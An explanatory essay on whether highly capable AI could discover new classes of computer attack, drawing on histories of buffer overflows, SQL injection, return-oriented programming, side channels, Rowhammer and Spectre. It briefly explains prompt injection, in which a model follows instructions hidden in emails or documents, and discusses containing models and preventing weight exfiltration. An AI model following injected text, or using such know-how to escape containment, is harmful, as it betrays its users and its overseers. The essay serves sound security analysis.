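# Would highly capable AI discover attack classes that humans have not conceived of?

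## What an attack class is, and when one counts as new

Every defence in computer security relies on security assumptions, which are conditions that must hold for the defence to work, whether or not anyone wrote them down. An attack class is a family of attacks that all break the same kind of security assumption. Specialists have described many classes, and most of the flaws found in a given year belong to one of them. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University calls the discovery of a novel class uncommon. When a new class is discovered, defences that had looked sound are no longer enough.

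AI systems now find software flaws too, and their developers rely on ordinary computer defences to confine the most capable models and to stop thieves from copying them. So it matters whether a system much better than people at finding flaws would find only more of the familiar kinds, or also kinds that no person has thought of.

### The basic terms, with a web browser as the example

A web browser routinely runs code that strangers wrote. When a reader opens a news page, the site sends small programs that run on the reader's own machine, perhaps next to a tab where the reader is logged in to a bank. Browsers have a rule for this, called the same-origin policy, that code from one site may not read another site's data.

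A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its security rules forbid, such as a browser bug that lets a news page read a bank page. Official definitions vary, and NIST's *vulnerability*, a glossary entry from the US standards agency, lists more than a dozen from government documents, including "The inability to withstand adversity." An exploit is a working use of one or more vulnerabilities, and a flaw can exist in a browser for years without an exploit.

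A zero-day is a vulnerability not yet known to those who could fix it, in this case the browser's maker. Published counts often use a narrower definition. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026) counted 90 zero-days for 2025 in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, but their group at Google includes a flaw only if attackers used it before a patch came out. The total therefore excludes flaws that someone has found but not used.

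The browser's attack surface is every point where an attacker can affect or observe it. It includes the page's code, the images and documents the browser opens, and how long its operations take. Timing is a side channel, a by-product of computing that leaks information.

An isolation boundary is a barrier meant to stop one program or machine from affecting or reading another. Browsers often ran code from several websites inside one process, a running program with its own region of memory, and relied on internal checks to keep the sites apart (Google, 2018). Spectre, an attack that exploits the way processors run instructions before knowing whether they are needed, defeated those checks. Chromium's *Post-Spectre Threat Model Re-Think*, written for the open-source project behind Google's Chrome, concluded that engineers must assume a page's code can read everything in the memory of the process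 that hosts it. This holds even if the browser's programmers made no mistakes. Browser makers made the attack less likely to succeed by changing their compilers and making the clocks available to pages less precise. Google thought a more effective remedy was Site Isolation, which tries to keep data worth stealing out of the process.

When the reader opens a chatbot in the same browser, the chatbot relies on model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model. Unless the developer has published them, they stay on the developer's servers, which send the reader only the model's answers. Isolation boundaries help keep them there. Exfiltration means moving data, including weights, out of a protected system without permission. Containment means keeping the model itself from acting on or communicating with the world except through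 permitted channels.

### Sorting attacks by the assumption they break

One can read a defence as an if-then statement, such as "if the browser's checks are the only way to reach another site's data, then two sites can safely share a process." An ordinary vulnerability means that one program did not meet the condition, perhaps because a programmer left out a check. Adding the check fixes it, and the statement still holds. A new class means that the condition itself was false, or that the defence depended on a condition nobody had noticed. Every system that relied on that condition is then vulnerable, however well it was built.

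Earlier work has also sorted flaws this way. Krsul (1998), in *Software Vulnerability Analysis*, classified them by the assumptions programmers make about the environment their program will run in, which often turn out to be false when it runs. *On Vulnerabilities, Constraints and Assumptions* also sorts vulnerabilities by constraints and assumptions, and claims to avoid ambiguity because each vulnerability fits a single category. That may be true once the categories exist, but it does not settle how broadly to word each assumption, which turns out to be the hard part.

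The industry's standard catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), is organised around makers' errors rather than the defenders' false beliefs that define an attack class. The American non-profit MITRE maintains this public list. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* describes a weakness as an underlying condition that can lead to vulnerabilities in a variety of products. OpenSSF's *Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE)* gives examples such as "Out-of-bounds Write" and "Improper Neutralization of Special Elements used in an SQL Command". The list consists mostly of coding errors, though it also covers design and hardware.

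The two schemes do not match one to one. Several CWE entries can fall under one broken assumption. When an attack defeats work that was correct by the standards of its day, there is no error to list until somebody recognises one, though MITRE does keep one arrangement of the list that researchers can use to look for theoretical gaps. CWE also uses the word "class" to mean a weakness described very abstractly, not an attack class.

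### Four degrees of novelty

People who find attacks tend to call them new, and in some sense they are usually right. It helps to say in which sense.

| Degree | What is new | What defenders have to do |
|---|---|---|
| New instance of a known class | One particular vulnerability | Patch the product |
| New combination of known techniques | The way the parts fit together | Break one link |
| New technique within a known class | The method of attack | Improve the defences against that class |
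| New class | The assumption that fails | Re-examine everything that relied on the assumption |

Nearly everything attackers are caught using is a new instance of a known class. Stone (2022), in *A Year in Review of 0-days Used In-the-Wild in 2021*, reviewed 58 zero-days for Project Zero, Google's team for finding such flaws. Memory corruption, the decades-old problem of programs reading or writing memory they should not touch, accounted for 39 of them, and only two stood out as novel. For 2022, Google's *The ups and downs of 0-days* classed 17 of 41 as variants of previously reported vulnerabilities. Charrier and colleagues still saw "known, yet prolific, problems" in 2025.

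Combinations are also common. The 2025 attacks on phones included several chains of three or more vulnerabilities. A chain can reach a target that none of its parts could reach alone, but defenders who know the parts can start with those. MITRE similarly says that when an attack depends on several weaknesses being present at once, which it calls a composite, removing any one of them eliminates or sharply reduces the risk.

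Stone's two exceptions were impressive new techniques, but neither was a new attack class. Both belonged to FORCEDENTRY, an attack on iPhones. One used a classic integer overflow, in which a number grows too big for the space set aside for it. Stone did not find the flaw especially notable, but two of her colleagues called the exploit one of the most technically sophisticated they had ever seen. The other escaped a sandbox, an isolation boundary around a risky program, using only logic errors, where attackers normally use memory corruption.

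These counts cover only attacks that somebody detected and disclosed. They also reflect what attackers needed, and Stone's complaint was that attackers could succeed with public methods and had no need to invest in novel ones. The counts therefore don't show that new classes are almost impossible to find.

### Two hard cases, and a third

Return-oriented programming is hard to place on the scale. By the mid-2000s many computers had a defence that let a region of memory be writable or executable, but not both, so an attacker who inserted code as data could not run it. Intel and AMD modified their processors to support this defence, and Windows, Linux and Mac OS X adopted it. In 2007 the computer scientist Hovav Shacham showed that an attacker could instead reuse fragments of code already present. The attacker still got in through an old flaw. Course notes from Rutgers University treat the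 technique as one of several options open to an attacker after a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data into a space than the space can hold. *Return-Oriented Programming* (Shacham, Buchanan and colleagues, 2008) calls it a generalisation of an earlier technique. This evidence suggests that it was a new technique within a known class.

Yet *When Good Instructions Go Bad* (Buchanan, Roemer and colleagues, 2008) argues that return-oriented programming was more than a minor extension. A category of defences, including virus scanners, relied on the assumption that keeping out malicious code would keep out malicious computation, and return-oriented programming made that assumption false. The paper, which Shacham co-wrote, also says that he had underrated his own attack. He had relied on peculiarities of one family of processors, but the attack turned out to work on a very different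 one too.

Return-oriented programming is a new technique if attacks are classified by the flaw that lets the attacker in. It is also a new class, though clearly derived from an earlier attack, if they are classified by the assumption the defence depended on. The second criterion matters more when judging whether a defence will hold.

A different difficulty is that the same attack can be seen as a new class or as an example of an older problem, as with SQL injection. SQL is a language for giving commands to databases, and in this attack, text that a visitor types into a web form runs as a command. The people who described it in the 1990s saw it as a new class. But *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, presents it as one example of a recurring problem, the mishandling of data and instructions, which also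 lies behind buffer overflow attacks. Schneier on Security's *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) traces the problem back to the 1960s, when a toy whistle from a cereal box could get free calls from an AT&T pay phone because commands to the switch travelled along the same path as voices. On that view, the problem was already about thirty years old when SQL injection was described.

Worded broadly enough, every attack is old, and worded narrowly enough, every attack is new. A workable rule is to ask whether the known remedy carried over. The phone system's remedy was a separate channel for commands, which became standard in the 1980s and made no database any safer. Databases needed parameterised queries, which stop the database from ever treating a visitor's text as a command. So SQL injection counts as a new class. (The remedy works where people use it. David C reports that SQL injection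 is now rare in websites, while Charrier and colleagues found it common among the flaws attackers used against web-facing business appliances in 2025.)

Prompt injection is a good test of the rule. In this attack, a language model reading content such as an email or a job application follows instructions hidden in the text. Schneier on Security puts it in the same family as the whistle. David C calls it a new class and thinks the comparison with SQL injection is dangerous, because a language model has no built-in line between data and instructions for a remedy to enforce. He would rather treat it as a "confused deputy" problem, an older category in which an attacker gets a privileged program to act on their behalf, but he says the risk cannot be removed in the classical way either. Prompt injection is therefore a new class by this rule, because it is related to both older categories but the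 remedies for neither can remove it.

Under this rule, an AI system that applied an old idea in a setting where the old remedies fail would have found a new attack class. That standard is easier to meet than the phrase "attack classes that humans have not conceived of" might suggest.

### Three meanings of "not conceived of"

The phrase "humans have not conceived of" is also ambiguous about which humans it means. It can mean that nobody has published the attack, which is the only version outsiders can check. An intelligence agency, a company or a criminal group may still know of an unpublished attack and keep it secret. The phrase can also mean that nobody anywhere knows of the attack, which no one can establish.

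Attackers certainly keep some individual vulnerabilities secret. Stone points out that they do not share what they are using, and Google noted that some flaws researchers reported in 2022 turned out to be already known to attackers. Attackers could keep a whole attack class secret in the same way.

For most defenders, an attack that others keep secret is much the same as one that nobody has thought of, because they have prepared for neither. The difference also matters less than one might expect when judging an AI system's abilities. If a system worked out an attack class that an agency had hidden for ten years, and the idea had not leaked into its training data, it would have made the same conceptual step as the agency. Repeating a published attack class would be much weaker evidence that the system can discover new ones.

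### The argument in four premises

The case for expecting highly capable AI to find new attack classes, and for worrying about it, needs four premises:

1. Undiscovered attack classes remain.
2. AI can make the conceptual step needed to find one.
3. A capable system would have the access and the reason to do so.
4. The result would defeat defences now relied on.

Premises 1 and 2 together establish only that AI could find a new class. Premise 3 is needed to show that it would, and premise 4 to show that the discovery would be a serious problem.

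Each of these conditions can fail separately. Whether undiscovered classes remain depends more on computers than on AI. If people have already found nearly all of them, even a superhuman system would be left with new instances, combinations and techniques, though those could do plenty of damage. The conceptual step needs its own evidence, because a system might find ten thousand new instances without ever questioning an assumption that the people it learned from took for granted. A model might also have access to hardware for experiments but no reason of its own to run them, in which case a person directing it could supply one.

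Premise 4 depends on how much of today's protection is class-independent, meaning that it limits harm even when defenders don't know the kind of attack. Site Isolation is partly class-independent, though like every defence it rests on assumptions. If the bank's data is in a different process from the news page, an attack that can read only the news page's process can't get that data, whatever method it uses.

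## How new classes of software attack were found

Programmers knew about the flaw behind the buffer overflow, the oldest well-documented attack class in software, long before most of them thought it dangerous.

### Buffer overflows

Input that is too long for the space set aside for it can overwrite whatever comes next in memory. At Bell Labs, where Ken Thompson and Dennis Ritchie wrote the UNIX operating system, people understood this and mostly didn't mind. Their colleague Douglas McIlroy (2026), in *Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape ;)*, recalls that it was easy to assume nobody would type a 200-character line. Ritchie once fed a line of a couple of thousand characters to every program in a standard directory. Many crashed, but a crash seemed to be just an ungraceful way of refusing the input. McIlroy (2014), in *Bugs in V6 'dcheck'*, writes that the idea that an attacker could turn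 a mundane bug into a security hole "was not a commonplace back then".

An example from that period resurfaced in late 2025, when somebody found a tape with the only known copy of the 1973 version of UNIX. Its "su" program, which gives a user another user's privileges in return for a password, reserves space for 100 characters but never checks the password's length. Coopersmith (2026), in *Buffer overflow in /bin/su from UNIX v4*, reported in March that the flaw now had an official vulnerability number.

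A warning already existed when that program was new. *Memory Corruption Attacks* (Meer, 2010) traces the first documented overflow attack to a 1972 planning study that a panel wrote for the US Air Force. The panel described an operating system that copied data for users without properly checking the addresses they gave. A user could overwrite part of the system, insert code and "seize control of the machine". The problem was a bad address rather than an overlong line, but in both cases the program let the user decide where data would be written. The panel thought such oversights were almost inevitable because so many people worked on each system that somebody would forget a check.

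Judging by McIlroy's evidence, the warning did not change habits at Bell Labs. But some users worked out part of it for themselves. Toomey (2026), in the same *Buffer overflow found/fixed in v4 tape ;)* thread, quoted an October 1978 newsletter about a site that needed two days of cleanup after an administrator accidentally left the UNIX source code readable for about 30 minutes. Users copied the code in that time and found that the login program did not check password length properly, so an intruder could supply both a password and the stored answer the computer would check it against.

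By 1978, most programmers thought overlong input could crash a program, and a few people knew that it could also change adjacent data. The next step, making the program run the attacker's code, became public on 2 November 1988, when Robert Tappan Morris, a student at Cornell, released a self-spreading program onto an internet of about 60,000 computers. The Morris worm reached thousands of them. One way it got in was through "fingerd", a small program that gave out information about a machine's users.

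In a later email that Meer reproduces, Morris said he had already heard people worry about an overflow changing the next variable in memory. While reading the source code of fingerd, he thought of using an overflow to insert code and make the program jump to it. The 1972 panel had described much the same result, but specialists were still impressed in 1988. Vixie (1988), in *a holiday gift from Robert "wormer" Morris*, wrote within days that he had long known about another hole the worm used, in a mail program, and had thought it common knowledge, but that the bug in fingerd was "a big surprise". Nagle (1988), in his reply, was less surprised and pointed to the old trick with long login passwords.

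The assumption that overlong input threatens only reliability was wrong, but it survived the Internet worm. Spafford (1991), in *The Internet Worm Incident*, observed that experienced programmers kept using library routines they knew did not check lengths, and that a forthcoming standard for the C programming language would include those routines. He expected new flaws of the same kind to appear as memories of the worm faded.

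For some years, exploiting an overflow remained a specialist's skill. After somebody published a working exploit for a Linux program in December 1995, people were still wondering a month later how it worked, according to the researcher Nate Lawson, quoted in Threatpost's *Decades On, Buffer Overflows Still the Target*. In November 1996, *Smashing The Stack For Fun And Profit*, which Elias Levy wrote under the pen name Aleph One, explained the method to a wider audience in the online hacker magazine Phrack. Levy broke no new assumption, and others had circulated notes on the subject the year before. But an article in ;login:, the USENIX association's magazine, credits him with explaining the central idea in two short paragraphs, and a flood of published overflows followed. By 1998, buffer overflows accounted for nine of the 13 advisories from CERT, the emergency response centre set up in the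 weeks after the worm.

An attack too serious to ignore came 16 years after the Air Force panel's warning, and the technique became common knowledge eight years later.

### Format strings

McIlroy recalls that a paper later announced the same result as Ritchie's casual experiment, and that the reaction at Bell Labs was "So what else is new?" He doesn't name the paper, but it was probably the one that introduced fuzz testing, the practice of feeding programs random input to see what breaks.

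That work began when one of the researchers was connected to his workstation from home over a phone line during a thunderstorm, and the rain put stray characters on the line that kept crashing basic programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989), in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*, then tested 88 programs on seven versions of UNIX with streams of random characters. On each system, between 24% and 33% of the programs crashed or hung. Most of the causes were familiar, including the unchecked routine that the worm had exploited. Miller and colleagues noted the security risk of overflows.

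They also found a more unusual bug in the command interpreter csh. C programs often print messages using a template, called a format string, in which special codes mark where to insert a number or a piece of text. When csh could not find an old command that the user had asked it to repeat, it put the user's words into an error message and passed the whole message to the printing routine as the template. The routine then treated any codes in the user's words as formatting instructions. Random input caused the first crash, and the researchers then wrote a second input by hand that made csh try to print a number 888,888,888 characters wide.

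They had understood the mechanism, shown that a user could control it, and named the assumption that the routine would always receive text that was "safe to print". They called the bug one of the most interesting errors they had found, blamed it on an unusual interaction and a little careless programming, and recommended a simpler printing routine. Cousins (1989) described the bug to a wider audience that June in *A tiny bug in Csh which could be quite painful*, posted on an online forum for UNIX bugs. He did not mention security, but he had tried the bug on almost every machine he could find and suggested that readers experiment with other codes because the results could be interesting.

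They had missed, or at least not written down, that the codes can do more than spoil a display. One rarely used code writes to memory instead of printing. A user who controls the template can therefore read and change a running program's memory, and often take over the program.

Tymm Twillman made that connection publicly ten years later, while auditing the source code of ProFTPD, a file server. He posted a one-line correction on 17 September (Twillman, 1999, *proftpd 1.2.0pre6 patch*) and the attack three days later. The faulty line already limited how much text the routine could write, which is the normal precaution against an overflow, but the limit did not prevent this attack. Format strings therefore count as a new class, even though they corrupted memory just as overflows did.

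Wide recognition took another nine months. In June 2000 somebody published an attack of this kind on WU-FTPD, a more popular file server. According to the posting's title, that server had been vulnerable to remote attack since at least 1994. A short paper published the same day explained the general idea. Once people knew what to look for, the flaws were easy to find. *Memory Errors*, by van der Veen, dutt-Sharma and colleagues, notes that format string flaws are usually simple to spot and trivial to fix. The survey also says that researchers first discovered these flaws in 1999, but the flaws were already known by then and only the attack was new.

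### SQL injection

SQL injection became public in December 1998, when Jeff Forristal, writing as rain.forest.puppy, described it in the Phrack article *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities*. At the time, many companies were connecting their websites to databases. Developers usually wrote a database command with a gap, which the website filled with the visitor's text. They thought of that text as a value, such as a name to look up.

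Forristal noticed that the database could not detect this, because it received one string of characters and read all of it as SQL. He had told Microsoft, whose database he was writing about, and reported that the company did not consider it a problem. The company's position was defensible in a narrow sense, since the database worked as its manual described. The website also worked as its programmer intended. The assumption that failed was that text the website treated as a value would still be treated as a value when the database read it.

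Forristal's article covered the problem alongside several other weaknesses in web software for Windows, and did not use the name "SQL injection", which came later. Recognition took a few years but then became very widespread. When Meer sorted a public vulnerability database for his 2010 history of memory flaws, he could set aside whole ranges of entries at once because their titles all began with "SQL Injection in".

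### Reuse of a program's own code

The three classes so far came from people looking at ordinary software. Code reuse came from people looking at a defence.

After Aleph One's article, most overflow attackers put code into the stack, a region of memory meant for temporary data, and made the program run it. In April 1997 Alexander Peslyak, a programmer known as Solar Designer, released a change to Linux that stopped the computer from running anything stored on the stack. Van der Veen and colleagues describe this as the first defence aimed specifically at code injection through stack overflows.

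Four months later, Peslyak himself published a way around it. An attacker who cannot bring in their own code can use code the program has already loaded, and nearly every program loads a standard library containing powerful functions. In his message of 10 August 1997, he presented an improved version of the defence before describing the attack. People had discussed the idea for the attack on a Linux mailing list a few months earlier, and he thanked one of them by name, but nobody had yet publicly shown it working.

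In *Corrupted Memories of Memory Corruption*, a talk about how little credit the early contributors received, Bos describes how the idea then developed in stages. Also in 1997, Tim Newsham explained on the Bugtraq security mailing list that an attacker who controlled the stack could move through fragments of existing code "with a great degree of freedom", without having to call whole functions. He thought this was harder than the overflows of the day, but only a matter of programming. Rafal Wojtczuk, known as Nergal, defeated Peslyak's improved defence soon after it appeared, and in 2001 published advanced attacks on PaX, a stronger successor. In 2005 Sebastian Krahmer built a tool for combining short fragments of existing code.

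Earlier attacks had used code fragments to link library functions or to start code that the attacker had injected. Shacham's 2007 paper on return-oriented programming showed that fragments alone, without any functions, could carry out any computation an attacker wanted. Removing dangerous functions from the library would therefore not be enough to prevent attacks. Bos quotes a comment that credits the paper with turning a kind of exploitability into a mathematical property that can be proved as a theorem. He adds that Shacham cited his predecessors, but that later academics mostly cited only Shacham.

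It is hard to say when this class was discovered. The failed assumption, that keeping out an attacker's code also keeps out the attacker's computation, was in doubt by August 1997, but manufacturers still went on to adopt the defence widely. This was reasonable, because the defence stopped the simplest attacks and made the rest more work. But its limits had been public since the year of its first release, and a decade passed before most researchers saw code reuse as a general method. The article in ;login: suggests this was because people probably first saw such techniques as handy tricks in support of more important ones.

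### HTTP request smuggling

A request to a large website usually passes through at least one other machine before it reaches the web server. That machine may store copies of popular pages, spread the load or filter out attacks. To save time, it often sends many visitors' requests one after another over a single connection, so both machines must work out where each request ends.

In June 2005, *HTTP Request Smuggling*, a paper by Chaim Linhart, Amit Klein, Ronen Heled and Steve Orrin for the security company Watchfire, showed how an attacker can exploit two machines that interpret the same web traffic differently. The attacker sends a request with ambiguous information about its length. The first machine reads one request, while the second reads one request and the beginning of another. The leftover part can get past a filter, corrupt the stored copies that other visitors receive, or attach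 itself to the next person's request. The attack broke the assumption that all the machines along the path read the same series of requests. A reviewer who examined either machine alone might find no flaw more serious than some tolerance for malformed input.

Klein and his co-authors found this by comparing how real products handled irregular requests. Klein had published a related attack on web caches the year before. In an older precedent from 1998, Thomas Ptacek and Tim Newsham (the same Newsham) showed that an attacker could evade network monitoring systems by sending traffic that the monitor and the target computer would interpret differently.

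Software makers fixed some of the products in the 2005 paper, and most researchers moved on. The 2014 revision of the HTTP standard still warned about request smuggling by name, and Régis Leroy kept finding cases, which he presented at the DEF CON hacker conference in 2016. But few people tested live websites for request smuggling.

In August 2019, James Kettle of the security company PortSwigger presented *HTTP Desync Attacks*, which revived a 14-year-old class of attack called request smuggling. The attack exploits differences in how machines interpret where one web request ends and the next begins. Kettle attributed its neglect to its reputation for being difficult and for harming bystanders, since a careless test can damage a stranger's request. Meanwhile, websites had put more machines between visitor and server, which created more opportunities for the attack. Kettle devised a safer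 way to detect the problem, found further ways to make machines interpret requests differently, and used them on major sites, including PayPal's login page. Companies paid him more than $60,000 in rewards. He contributed new techniques and proof that the attack worked on major sites, but the class itself was already known.

### Three routes to a discovery

The first route is to take seriously an anomaly that others have ignored. Overflow and format string attacks were both found this way. People had already seen the crashes, and in the case of csh had published an accurate explanation of the cause. The later discoverer asked what somebody could make the program do, rather than why it failed. Twillman may never have heard of the csh bug, but everything he needed to know about the printing routine was available in 1989.

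Code reuse was found by a second route, in which a defence prompts someone to look for a way around it. Attackers had little reason to build a computation out of someone else's code while they could supply their own, until Peslyak's defence gave them one. The defence also rested on a more precise claim than anyone had made before about what an attacker supposedly could not do without. It probably helped that Peslyak tested this claim himself, since he had written the defence and knew exactly what it covered.

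In the third route, two components interpret the same input differently. Request smuggling is the plainest example, and SQL injection is another. Bos says that vulnerabilities lie "where abstractions break down". Abstractions are the simplified pictures that let a programmer use a component without knowing how it works inside. Finding these attacks takes someone who knows both components well enough to notice the mismatch, and organisations often give the two to different teams. The routes overlap, since in the csh bug, too, one part of a program treated some text as a message and another treated it as a template.

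Five cases are a small sample, and they are famous because the attacks turned out to matter, so they don't show how many anomalies people investigated for months without result. They are still relevant to the second premise, that AI can make the conceptual step needed to find a new class, because the step in these cases was smaller than it may sound. Morris and Twillman were reading source code, Forristal and the Watchfire researchers were studying how products behaved, and Peslyak was reviewing his own work. Shacham's proof is the closest to a theoretical breakthrough, and it came ten years after the first working attack.

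## How attacks on hardware, physical signals and ciphers were found

Several important attack classes came from people who studied what processor manuals leave out. A manual describes the result of each instruction, such as adding two numbers or fetching one from memory. But carrying out an instruction also takes time, uses power and gives off radio waves. Manufacturers omit most of this because it doesn't change the answers programs give.

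### Radio signals from cipher machines

During the Second World War, the US Army and Navy encrypted much of their teleprinter traffic with one-time tapes. A machine called a mixer combined each message with a tape of random characters used only once. No amount of calculation can break this encryption if the tape stays secret.

*TEMPEST*, a declassified history from the US National Security Agency, traces the discovery of a different weakness to Bell Labs, whose parent company had sold the military an encryption device called a mixer as secure. During a test in 1943, a researcher happened to notice that a spike appeared on an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory each time the mixer advanced a step. When he examined the spikes more closely, he found that he could read the message being encrypted.

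The Army's Signal Corps doubted that anyone could use such tiny signals outside a laboratory, and asked for proof. Bell's engineers set up in a building on Varick Street in New York, about 80 feet from a Signal Corps cipher centre, and recorded signals for about an hour. Three or four hours later they had recovered about 75% of the plaintext. Within about six months they had identified three separate leaks and a remedy for each, but their improved mixer needed so much casing that the equipment trapped heat and was hard to maintain. The Signal Corps turned it down and told commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across around each centre.

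After the war most of the people involved went back to civilian life, the files disappeared, and everyone apparently forgot the problem. In 1951 the CIA rediscovered it when it read messages from the same model of mixer a quarter of a mile down the signal line. This time government specialists tested every other cipher machine, and all of them radiated. They then found that the voltage on a machine's power line varied with the number of rotors moving, and that a microphone in the room could pick up enough of the machine's noise to reveal the text. Soundproofing made eavesdropping easier because it reduced echoes. The NSA gave the problem the cover name TEMPEST and, by its own account, specialists found new leaks faster than they could stop them.

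The public learned how easy this could be in 1985, when Wim van Eck, an engineer at the research laboratory of the Dutch postal and telephone service, published a study showing that an ordinary television set with modest additions could reproduce the picture on somebody else's computer screen from a distance. Engineers had long known that electronic equipment interfered with television reception and treated the interference as a nuisance, but van Eck asked whether it carried information. He noted that defence specialists had known about the danger for more than 20 years.

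### Timing and power

Ten years later, the American cryptographer Paul Kocher made another kind of leak public. In *Announce*, a message to an online mailing list, Kocher (1995) warned that quite a few existing products were at risk from an attack that found secret keys by measuring how long a system took to process messages. He published the full paper the next year.

Many systems for encrypting and signing messages calculate y<sup>x</sup> mod n, the remainder after raising a number y to a power x and dividing by n. An eavesdropper may know y and n, but x is the secret key. Cryptographers had studied the problem of working out x from the numbers alone and believed it was very hard. But x determines which multiplications the computer does, so it affects how long the calculation takes.

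Kocher's *Timing Attacks on Implementations of Diffie-Hellman, RSA, DSS, and Other Systems* showed that timing could reveal a whole key. Specialists already knew that timing could leak information, but they might reasonably have expected it to leak only a little, such as roughly how many ones the key contains in binary. The attack works because an attacker can test a guess about a small part of the key separately from the rest. The number of measurements needed therefore grows only in proportion to the key's length, whereas the work of trying every possible key doubles with each extra binary digit.

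Kocher tested this on an ordinary 120 MHz Pentium PC. With 250 timings, he calculated that a correct guess about part of a key would fit them better than a wrong one about 84% of the time, and in his trials it did about 88% of the time. He cautioned that his attacks on some common ways of speeding up the calculation were still theoretical.

Adding random delays gives limited protection, because an attacker can average them out by taking more measurements. Kocher proposed disguising the input before the calculation, a method he adapted from blind signatures, which let somebody sign a message without seeing it. The mathematicians Hevia and Kiwi called his attack "an ingenious new type". It was new for defenders because cryptographers who had checked all the mathematics now had to check the running time too.

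In 1999 Kocher, Joshua Jaffe and Benjamin Jun described a similar attack based on power consumption. Smart cards, such as bank cards, keep a secret key inside a chip, and designers assumed that the chip could use the key without revealing it to whoever held the card. But a chip draws slightly different amounts of power depending on the data it handles. A single difference is usually too small to see, but statistical analysis of many operations can reveal it. Suitable measuring equipment cost less than $400. Kocher, Jaffe and Jun attributed such flaws partly to cipher designers, programmers and hardware engineers not reviewing each other's work.

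By 1955, American codemakers had seen power lines leak information about the workings of cipher machines. *Spectre Attacks* (Kocher, Genkin and colleagues, 2018) dates the introduction of side-channel attacks to the late 1990s, which is roughly right for published attacks on ciphers.

### Rowhammer

The next case involved computer memory that failed to keep its contents. Main memory, or DRAM, stores each bit as an electric charge in a tiny cell. The charge leaks away, so the memory refreshes every cell at least once every 64 milliseconds. Manufacturers have made the cells smaller and packed them more tightly, and cells that are close together can disturb each other.

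Kim, Daly and colleagues (2014) showed in *Flipping Bits in Memory Without Accessing Them* that a program could cause such a disturbance on purpose. If it accessed one row of cells often enough, some cells in nearby rows lost their charge before the next refresh, and their data changed. Kim and colleagues stated the two rules this broke: reading from memory should not change anything, and writing should change only the address written to. Practically all software relies on these rules, including software that has been proved correct.

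This work required a laboratory, where the researchers plugged memory modules into programmable circuit boards that let them control each access precisely. They kept the boards in a heated chamber, normally at 50°C. Of 129 modules from three major manufacturers, 110 produced errors, including every module made in 2012 and 2013. In the worst cases, one cell in 1,700 was susceptible. The team also produced the errors on ordinary Intel and AMD computers, where the same module gave 59 errors in the AMD machine and nearly 23,000 in one of the Intel machines.

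Manufacturers had seen disturbance errors as early as the Intel 1103, the first commercial DRAM chip, and had tried ever since to insulate cells better and screen out bad chips. Intel had applied for patents on the "row hammer" problem in 2012. In *Retrospective*, Mutlu (2023) therefore claims only that the 2014 paper he co-wrote was the first "scientific and detailed" account.

Kim and colleagues thought that with some engineering effort their program could crash a system or perhaps take it over, but they left that for future research because they mainly wanted to understand and prevent the errors. Mark Seaborn and Thomas Dullien built working exploits at Google and published them in March 2015. One let an ordinary program gain control of all the memory in a Linux laptop. In the analysis quoted by eWeek, they suggested that vendors may have treated the problem as "only a reliability issue"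 and assumed it was too hard to exploit. The 2014 paper was the only public material they had seen that discussed security.

In *RowHammer*, Mutlu and Kim call the RowHammer fault perhaps the first circuit failure to cause a practical and widespread security vulnerability. But its history is much like that of the buffer overflow, which engineers had also long treated as a reliability problem.

### Spectre and Meltdown

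Processors save time by guessing which instructions will come next and starting on them early. If the guess is wrong, the processor discards the results and restores the values the program can see. According to Kocher and colleagues, designers had assumed that the discarded work did not matter for security because the program still behaved correctly. But that work can change the cache, a small store of recently used data that the processor can read faster than main memory. An attacker who gets the processor to handle a secret during the discarded work may be able to recover it later from differences in timing. The attack affected processors from Intel, AMD and ARM.

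A related attack, Meltdown, let ordinary programs read the memory of the kernel, the core of the operating system. Lipp, Schwarz and colleagues (*Meltdown*, 2018) read it at up to 503 kilobytes a second without exploiting any software bug. According to Communications of the ACM, the attack affected most Intel processors and some ARM designs but apparently no AMD processors.

Lipp and colleagues found no security problem in the abstract definition of how the processor computes, only in the actual hardware. Intel (2018) made a similar point in its own defence, saying that a susceptible processor could still be working within its intended specification. Kocher and colleagues thought the specification was inadequate, and asked for one that would let hardware and software designers know what a processor may and may not leak.

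#### More than twenty years of hints

Sibert, Porras and Lindell warned in *The Intel 80×86 processor architecture* (1995) that properties of Intel's processors could have unexpected and undesirable results in secure systems. They also discussed why people examined hardware protection much less closely than software. Hackaday's *Spectre and Meltdown Attackers Always Have the Advantage* (2018) mentions a paper from the 1990s, probably the same one, that warned about fetching data into the cache across privilege boundaries. Kocher's 1996 timing paper named the cache as a source of leaks, and other researchers built working cache attacks from about 2005.

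In 2013 Ralf Hund, Carsten Willems and Thorsten Holz found that when an ordinary program tries to read kernel memory, the processor carries out much of the read before denying access. An attacker could use this to learn how the kernel was laid out in memory, though not what it contained. In 2016 another group showed that the processor's predictions leaked information too. Fogh (2018), in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision*, compares this research to mapping unknown territory, and writes that by the end of 2016 Meltdown was "surrounded on all sides".

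Anders Fogh worked for a German security company and studied processors mostly in his spare time. Taipei Times (2018) reports that he discussed the theory with Daniel Gruss of Graz University of Technology at a Las Vegas conference in August 2016. Gruss told him that chipmakers would have found such an obvious flaw in testing. Gruss's colleague Michael Schwarz was just as doubtful that November. Around the new year, Fogh connected the idea to the processor's early guesses (speculative execution), and in March 2017 he took it to the Graz team. They were busy with other work and, like Fogh, still sceptical. On 28 July, Fogh (2017) reported in *Negative Result* that his attempt to read kernel memory had failed.

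#### Four more routes to the same flaw

By then Jann Horn of Google's Project Zero had already succeeded. *How a 22-Year-Old Discovered the Worst Chip Flaws in History* (Davies, 2018) describes how Horn began reading Intel's processor manuals, which run to thousands of pages, in late April 2017. He wanted to check that the processor could handle some demanding code he had written, and was not looking for a flaw in it. The manuals explained that data fetched after a wrong guess stayed in the chip's memory, and Horn realised that an attacker might be able to read it. He reported the flaws to Intel, AMD and ARM on 1 June.

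The decisive fact was in a manual that anybody could read, but Horn also drew on other people's research. He knew the Graz team's work on timing, and his colleague Felix Wilhelm pointed him to related research that gave him what he called "a big aha moment". Gruss was therefore a little generous when he later said that Horn, unlike the teams that came after him, had been "working from scratch".

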